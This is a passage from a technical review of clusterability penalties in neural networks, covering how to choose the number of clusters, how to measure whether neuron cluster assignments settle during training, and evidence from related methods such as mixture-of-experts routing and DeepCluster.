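For a fixed assignment, the most reliable way to choose the number of clusters, k, is to test several values and limit the loss of accuracy. The analyst could train networks with k = 2, 4, 8 and 16 at several penalty strengths and discard those that lose more than, say, half a percentage point. Among the rest, the best choice is the largest k for which deleting the cross-cluster weights does little damage. This takes many training runs, but it measures the loss of accuracy, which the Pythia results leave out.

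A less compute-intensive method is to look for gaps between the eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian. Since each disconnected piece of a graph adds one eigenvalue of 0, a large jump after the k-th smallest eigenvalue suggests k clusters. This method needs weights that already have some structure, so it helps little before training from scratch.

The gaps can also be ambiguous. In the 4 × 4 example from the first section, the first three eigenvalues are 0, 0.4 and 0.8, so the first two gaps are equal.

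In a deep network, the largest gap between eigenvalues can give the wrong number of clusters. For example, five layers, counting the inputs and outputs, might form four disconnected clusters with uniform weights inside and the same total weight in every matrix. The first four eigenvalues are 0, the next four are about 0.29, and the ninth is 1. The largest gap comes after the eighth eigenvalue because each cluster also splits fairly easily into early and late layers. Calculating the eigenvalues for one matrix at a time avoids this problem, because they then jump from 0 to 1 after the fourth.

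Community detection can find the number of clusters along with the labels. The algorithm that Lange and colleagues use begins with all neurons in one cluster and works in two stages:

1. Split a cluster in two according to the signs of an eigenvector, and keep the split only if it raises Q. Repeat this for the new clusters until no split helps.
2. Pick neurons at random and reconsider their labels, with a new, empty cluster among the options. Accept some moves that slightly lower Q, so that the search can escape a poor solution.

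The algorithm allows as many clusters as there are neurons, but it rarely found more than six in a layer of 64. It also found about two to six clusters in untrained networks. Lange and colleagues suggest that this number reflects the MNIST dataset more than training. The number could equally reflect the algorithm, since they tested no other dataset and maximising modularity tends to produce a few large clusters. The number of clusters found this way is better evidence of learned structure if it differs from the number in untrained or shuffled networks.

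With soft assignments, an analyst who has only a rough idea of the number of clusters can set a range. In the method of Neocosmos and colleagues, the number of columns in the membership matrix sets the maximum, and a constraint sets the minimum. An analyst can request an exact number by making the two equal. In roughly 2,000 experiments, the result violated the constraint only once, when the researchers asked for at least seven clusters in a graph that had five. Increasing the constraint's weight from 1 to 1,000 fixed this.

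The method almost always returned exactly the minimum number of clusters when that minimum was equal to or above the true number, so a minimum that is too high can force it to split real clusters. When the minimum was below the true number, the number of clusters found varied. Neocosmos and colleagues suggest gradually narrowing the range of allowed cluster numbers and keeping the number with the highest modularity, but they did not test this procedure.

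They also offer a version of the constraint that sets a minimum cluster size, which in a clusterability penalty would prevent nearly empty clusters without requiring equal sizes. However, all the synthetic graphs had strong clusters, so it is unclear how good the results would be in a network with weaker ones.

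## Do learned assignments settle or keep changing?

There seem to be no published measurements of how often neurons change clusters under a clusterability penalty, so the answer depends on calculations and related methods. Calculations suggest that a strong penalty can lock neurons into their first clusters within about 50 steps, even if those clusters arose by chance. A weaker penalty and noisy training can keep neurons switching clusters. In related methods, assignments settle in some cases and keep changing in others, sometimes on the same data.

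### Measuring churn

As with periodic reclustering, an analyst has to match the labels of two checkpoints before counting moves. The Hungarian algorithm can find the one-to-one renaming T that makes as many labels as possible agree. *Deep Clustering with a Dynamic Autoencoder* (2019) uses it to compare clusters with true classes. Replacing the true classes with the labels from the previous checkpoint gives a formula for churn:

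$$\text{churn} = 1 - \max_T \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[g_t(i) = T(g_{t-1}(i))\right]$$

g<sub>t</sub>(i) is the label of neuron i at checkpoint t, n is the number of neurons, and the bracket equals 1 if the labels agree and 0 if they don't.

Two other measures need no matching. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) looks at every pair of neurons and counts how often the two clusterings agree on whether the pair belongs together. It then corrects for chance, so identical clusterings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how well one set of labels predicts the other:

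$$\text{NMI}(A, B) = \frac{I(A; B)}{\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}}$$

I is the information the two sets of labels share, and H is the entropy of each set.

The three measures have very different scales. The table shows what happens when two clusters of 32 neurons exchange members.

| Neurons exchanged by each cluster | Churn | ARI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 25% | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 50% | −0.02 | 0 |

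NMI is not corrected for chance, which matters when clusters are small. In *Data-Driven Discovery of Feature Groups in Clinical Time Series*, Sergeev, Burger and colleagues (2025) tested random groupings of six variables that belonged in three groups, and found an average ARI of 0.00 but an average NMI of 0.40. For 64 neurons in equal clusters, two random groupings have an NMI of about 0.05 with four clusters and 0.23 with eight. ARI is therefore safer for comparing different numbers of clusters, while churn is easier to interpret.

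Measuring churn between two checkpoints misses any neuron that leaves its cluster and returns in between. Recording the step at which each neuron last moved catches these cases. The analyst should also report how much of the squared weight belongs to the neurons that moved, because inactive neurons can change cluster often without affecting anything.

### Settling within a run and agreement between runs

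Low churn means that the labels have stopped changing in one run, but another run might settle on different clusters.

Because hidden neurons are interchangeable, neuron 17 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 17 in a network that started from different random weights. The analyst would have to match the hidden neurons before comparing their labels, but wouldn't have to match the inputs or outputs.

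A simpler test is to start two runs from the same weights, with the same order of training examples but different initial labels. If the two runs' final labels have an ARI near 1, the weights and the task determine the clusters. If both runs have low churn but the ARI is near 0, each run has probably kept its initial labels. By the symmetry argument, this probably does little harm when a wide network trains from scratch, but in a fine-tuned network, at least one run could be stuck with poor labels.

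### Why early labels can lock in

Suppose a neuron has a squared weight of 1.0 to its own cluster and 0.9 to another. If the penalty acts alone and shrinks cross-cluster weights by 2% per step, the squared weight to the other cluster after 50 steps is

$$0.9 \times 0.98^{2 \times 50} \approx 0.12$$

The neuron now has more than eight times as much squared weight connecting it to its own cluster as to the other cluster, even if the weights inside its cluster have not grown. At the start, a small change in the weights could have moved it to the other cluster, but now training on the task would first have to rebuild most of the lost connection.

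The initial lead may have been noise. If the neuron has 16 independent, normally distributed weights to each cluster, the total squared weight to a cluster has a standard deviation of about 35% of its mean (√(2/16) ≈ 0.35). Two clusters then differ by at least the ratio of 1.0 to 0.9 more than 80% of the time. These chance differences are smaller in wider layers, but any lead before training is still noise.

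This calculation assumes that the neurons at the other end of the connections stay in their clusters. If several of them switch early on, the neuron's totals change, and it may still switch. Lock-in is therefore most likely once the neighbouring layers have settled.

### Why neurons may keep moving

During training, the task gradient can reverse the effect of the penalty. Under plain gradient descent, −λC only weakly opposes the growth of a cross-cluster weight that is close to zero. If a connection to another cluster would reduce the task loss, the task gradient can rebuild the weight, and the neuron may eventually belong in that cluster.

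Noise from minibatches, the small samples of data used for each training step, can also move a neuron between two clusters if it is connected almost equally to both. For example, if its squared weights to them are 1.00 and 0.99 and noise changes the difference with a standard deviation of 0.02, the order reverses at about 31% of checks.

Such near-ties should not last long under a strong penalty. If the penalty shrinks each weight to the other cluster by 2% per step, the squared weight to that cluster falls from 0.99 to 0.66 in ten steps. A near-tie can persist if training on the task maintains both sets of connections, so a neuron that keeps switching may be serving both clusters. It could also be inactive, with weights too small for the difference between clusters to mean much.

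Methods that use eigenvectors have another source of instability. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far an eigenvector can rotate when the matrix changes. In one common form, the angle θ between the old and new eigenvectors satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{2\,\lVert E \rVert}{\text{gap}}$$

where ‖E‖ is the size of the change in the matrix and the gap is the distance from the eigenvalue to its nearest neighbour. A small gap permits a large rotation. If two eigenvalues are 0.40 and 0.41, a change of 0.01 in the term that links their eigenvectors rotates both by about 32°. With eigenvalues of 0.40 and 0.80, the same change rotates them by only 1.4°.

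The stability of spectral clustering with k clusters depends on the gap between eigenvalues k and k + 1. If the first k eigenvectors only rotate among themselves, the distances between neurons stay the same, and so do the clusters. In the 4 × 4 example, the gap after the second eigenvalue is 0.4, so the split into two clusters is fairly stable. The third and fourth eigenvalues are equal, so a split into three is arbitrary.

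### A limit on the number of moves

Discrete moves must eventually stop under two conditions. The total objective F = L<sub>CE</sub> − λC must never rise, and each move must lower it by at least some fixed amount δ. If F starts at F<sub>0</sub> and cannot fall below F<sub>min</sub>, the number of moves m satisfies

$$m \le \frac{F_0 - F_{\min}}{\delta}$$

For a single matrix, F<sub>min</sub> is at least −λ, because the cross-entropy cannot be negative and C cannot exceed 1. Suppose λ = 40, the initial cross-entropy is 2.3, and C starts at 0.25. Then F starts at −7.7 and can fall by at most 32.3. If the program accepts only moves that raise C by at least 0.001, then δ = 0.04, and it can make at most 807 moves.

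Changes to the weights also lower F, so fewer moves are possible as training goes on. Once the cross-entropy has fallen to 0.1 and C has reached 0.99, F can fall by only another 0.5, enough for at most 12 more moves.

The minimum improvement δ is necessary when the weights change between moves, because without it a program could make endless moves with smaller and smaller improvements. With fixed weights, any rule that always lowers F must stop, because there are only finitely many labellings.

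Real training breaks the guarantee because F sometimes rises. A minibatch gradient can point in the wrong direction for the full dataset, and a step can be too large. If R is the sum of all these rises, the limit becomes

$$m \le \frac{F_0 - F_{\min} + R}{\delta}$$

R can grow as long as training continues. With δ = 0.04, an average rise of 0.0004 per step allows one extra move every 100 steps. Lowering the learning rate should reduce these rises and make moves rarer.

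The guarantee also fails if clusters are scored by a penalty added to the loss and the analyst increases λ during training, or if the program picks new clusters by a different criterion from the one in the loss. Even when the guarantee holds, it only means that the assignments stop changing, and the final ones may still be poor.

### Evidence from penalties on long connections

Liu and colleagues and Soligo and colleagues use methods that swap neurons to shorten connections, but they do not seem to report how many swaps their programs accepted or how often neurons changed position.

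The swaps in Liu and colleagues' method meet part of the condition above, since each one lowers the connection cost without changing the prediction loss. But the method sets no minimum improvement for a swap, and in the formula experiments λ rises tenfold after 5,000 steps, which raises the total loss and allows more swaps.

Liu and colleagues show how the connections of a small classifier changed over 20,000 training steps. Up to step 3,000, the useful neurons connected to both outputs. Training then gradually removed the connections to one output. So the structure was still changing after 15% of training, but these changes could have happened without any swaps.

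Soligo and colleagues provide some evidence on whether different runs produce the same modules. In two of their three grid worlds, networks with different random starts developed the same structure, with one module for each axis of movement. In the third, they found two structures, one of which had an action with no connection to the rest of the network. They compared the modules' functions in a few example networks, not the labels of individual hidden neurons.

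### Groups of clinical variables

Sergeev and colleagues publish records of how cluster assignments change during training. Such records are missing for clusterability penalties. Their networks predict outcomes for intensive-care patients from measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. The method clusters these variables by the embedding weights that turn each measurement into a vector, and updates the clusters after every training step. Each cluster then passes through its own small network.

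Unlike a clusterability penalty, the method groups inputs rather than hidden neurons, and it groups them by how similar their weights are rather than by how strongly they are connected.

The table shows six histories, each from a single run. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, averaged over three runs, and higher is better. HiRID and MIMIC-III are datasets of patient records.

| Task | Clustering algorithm | What happened to the groups | Score | Best score with expert groups |
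|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiRID, circulatory failure | Soft Gaussian mixture | Never changed | 0.403 | 0.406 |
| HiRID, mortality | K-means | Settled in the first few iterations | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| HiRID, mortality | Fuzzy k-means | Changed slowly throughout | 0.629 | 0.627 |
| MIMIC-III, mortality | K-means | Never changed | 0.525 | 0.526 |
| MIMIC-III, mortality | Fuzzy k-means | Settled about halfway through | 0.523 | 0.526 |
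| MIMIC-III, decompensation | Fuzzy k-means | Collapsed into one group | 0.386 | 0.380 |

How long learned assignments keep changing can depend heavily on the clustering algorithm. On both mortality tasks, ordinary k-means settled almost immediately, while fuzzy k-means kept changing the groups for much longer. Their scores were nearly the same, so settling early did not noticeably reduce accuracy here.

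Sergeev and colleagues explain the unchanged groups as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. If the groups settle early, the rest of the network has more time to adapt to them.

The unchanged groups also raise doubts about what the groups mean. In the circulatory-failure model, three groups each contained a single laboratory measurement, and Sergeev and colleagues suggest that these groups could indicate specific medical conditions. But if the groups never changed, training did not discover them. The best version of this model started from k-means++, which chooses the first cluster centres partly at random. If the embedding weights were still untrained at that point, the groups were probably close to arbitrary. A clusterability penalty could likewise produce stable clusters that look meaningful only because people are good at finding explanations.

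The collapse helped in the decompensation task, since a model without groups scored 0.387 and beat the expert groups. The same collapse would be a failure for a clusterability penalty, even though the assignments would no longer change.

A run can also settle on the wrong groups. In the test with six variables, the learned groups had an average ARI of 0.23 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.51, so the method found the right pairs from only some starting points.

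The method has two features meant to make the groups more stable. One is a loss term that divides the distances within groups by the distances between group centres, so training makes the groups tighter and moves them apart. The other is a moving average of each centre:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\mu_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mu'$$

Here μ′ is the newly calculated centre. With α = 0.95, the centre moves only 5% of the way towards it at each update.

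Sergeev and colleagues report that averaging and the loss term both improved performance on several tasks, but they did not measure the effect of either on churn. The accuracy results show no clear pattern. For k-means on HiRID mortality, the score was 0.604 without averaging, 0.564 with α = 0.75 and 0.631 with α = 0.95. The loss term hurt performance when it was too strong. A coefficient of 0.1 lowered the score to 0.431, from 0.626 without the term.

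### Agreement between runs in models of biological neurons

Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, study how well cluster assignments agree between training runs, rather than how much they change during one run. Their networks predict how neurons in an animal's visual system respond to images or videos. Each biological neuron has its own weight vector in the network. Their method, DECEMber, adds a loss that gathers these vectors into clusters, and it updates each cluster's position and shape after every batch.

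Here the neurons have fixed identities, so the labels from different runs can be compared directly. The clusters contain neurons with similar weight vectors, not neurons that connect to each other.

In the marmoset retina, where distinct cell types are well established, three runs agreed almost perfectly, with an ARI of 0.96. In the mouse visual cortex, the clustering loss roughly doubled the ARI compared with clustering an ordinary trained model, but agreement did not peak at any particular number of clusters. Nellen and colleagues conclude that these neurons probably form a continuum instead of separate types. A network with no natural clusters could likewise produce different groups in each run, even if the assignments settle every time.

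Beyond a certain point, strengthening the loss made the clusters look more distinct in two-dimensional plots, but predictions got worse and agreement between runs did not improve. Clean separation when the loss is very strong is therefore weak evidence that the groups reflect the task.

Nellen and colleagues also found a form of collapse with the older clustering loss that their method builds on. In a simple test, the centres of two clearly separate clusters merged within a few iterations. Identical centres reduce that loss to zero, so the centres can stop moving without having found any clusters.

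### Routing in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that selects which experts process each token (a word or part of a word). The router learns to assign inputs to experts, whereas a clusterability penalty assigns neurons to clusters. The router also has no cross-cluster weights to shrink, so the lock-in calculation does not apply directly.

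The router can keep changing token assignments until late in training. In *StableMoE*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) recorded the last step at which each token's expert differed from its final one in a model called BASE Layer. After 20% of training, 40.9% of tokens had not yet settled, falling to 29.1% after half of training and 15.4% after 80%. These figures do not show how often each token moved, and some late changes may have been brief.

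Dai and colleagues address this by learning the routing for the first 6,000 of 60,000 steps while training a small second router to copy it. They then freeze the copy and use it for the rest of training. The table compares this method with others by test perplexity, where lower is better.

| Method | Assignment | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash Layer | Fixed before training | 19.25 | 15.79 |
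| Switch Transformer | Learned throughout | 19.20 | 16.21 |
| BASE Layer | Learned throughout | 19.69 | 15.75 |
| StableMoE | Learned, then frozen | 18.93 | 15.59 |

Learning the assignment and then freezing it worked best at both sizes, by a small margin. Fixed routing was about as good as routing that stayed flexible. The methods also differ in how they balance the experts and weight their outputs, so the table does not isolate the effect of freezing.

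Later work measures changes over shorter intervals. *ReMoE* (2024) compares a standard router, which activates the experts with the highest scores, with one that uses ReLU and can switch experts on and off gradually. With 16 or 32 experts, the standard router changed its choices two to three times as often. With eight experts, the difference shrank as the learning rate fell. A standard router can replace one strongly active expert with another in a single step, while with the ReLU router an expert's weight has to pass through zero. Soft cluster assignments may reduce abrupt changes in the same way. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) also reports fewer changes between checkpoints with normalized sigmoid gating, a different scoring function.

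*Grouter* (2026) returns to a structure chosen in advance and reports smooth training without sudden jumps in the gradients. It attributes the jumps in other methods to unstable routing. But one of those methods, Hash Layer, has fixed routing, so changing assignments cannot be the whole explanation.

### Reassignment in DeepCluster

*Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepCluster, which alternates between clustering images and training a network to predict the clusters. Training changes how the network describes each image, so the clusters change too.

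In DeepCluster, the normalized mutual information (NMI) between cluster assignments in successive epochs rose during training but stayed below 0.8, so many images kept changing cluster. Caron and colleagues report that this did no harm. However, DeepCluster needs the clusters only to train useful image features, and it restarts the prediction layer after each reclustering, as *Converge to Surprise* (2026) notes. The same amount of change would be a much bigger problem for an analyst who wants to study the clusters themselves.

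It is also hard to tell from the NMI how many images changed cluster. DeepCluster worked best with 10,000 clusters. With that many, two random groupings of the 1.3 million training images would have an NMI of about 0.47. If the NMI of 0.8 comes from that setting, it could mean that about a third of the images changed cluster, assuming that they moved to random clusters.

Churn varies among similar methods. *DC3DCD* (2023), which detects changes in 3D scans, quickly reached an NMI above 0.8 between epochs. In *Improving Deep Metric Learning by Divide and Conquer* (2021), the best model reclustered its images every two epochs, and about 25% to 40% of them changed cluster each time, even after label matching. Methods can therefore perform well on the main task with either low or high churn.

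### Ways to make an assignment settle

An analyst can train the network normally before adding the penalty. This warm-up lets the first labels reflect more than random weights. Nellen and colleagues tried warm-ups of 5 to 40 epochs and got the best agreement between runs with 10. The length hardly affected prediction quality. Soligo and colleagues got good results by increasing their penalty gradually between 20% and 30% of the way through training. During a long warm-up, the network may come to rely on connections that the penalty later has to remove.

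The program can move a neuron only when the improvement exceeds a set margin. This prevents constant switching between nearly tied clusters, and the margin serves as the minimum improvement δ in the limit on the number of moves. The margin has to suit the size of the layer. In a layer of 64 input neurons, the average neuron has about 1.6% of the total squared weight, so moving an average neuron can't raise C by more than 0.016. A margin of 0.01 would block almost every move, while 0.001 is about 6% of an average neuron's squared weight. Any margin also makes early mistakes harder to correct.

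Checking the labels less often makes noise less likely to move a neuron to another cluster, but, as with periodic reclustering, the current labels lock in if the wait is long. Averaging each neuron's squared weights over recent steps may be a better way to reduce noise, because the program can still check often. But the average reacts slowly to real changes, so it should cover fewer steps than lock-in takes.

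Freezing the labels partway through training prevents any later churn. Dai and colleagues' results suggest that an early freeze can work well, at least for routing. But freezing the labels doesn't by itself keep the cross-cluster weights small. Soligo and colleagues deleted small weights before removing their penalty, and the modules stayed isolated during further training. When they deleted nothing, they kept the penalty on so that the weights could not grow back.

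The main danger is freezing labels that settled by chance, so low churn alone is a poor reason to freeze. It is safer to run the test with two sets of initial labels first, and to freeze early only if both runs reach similar clusters or perform equally well without their cross-cluster weights.
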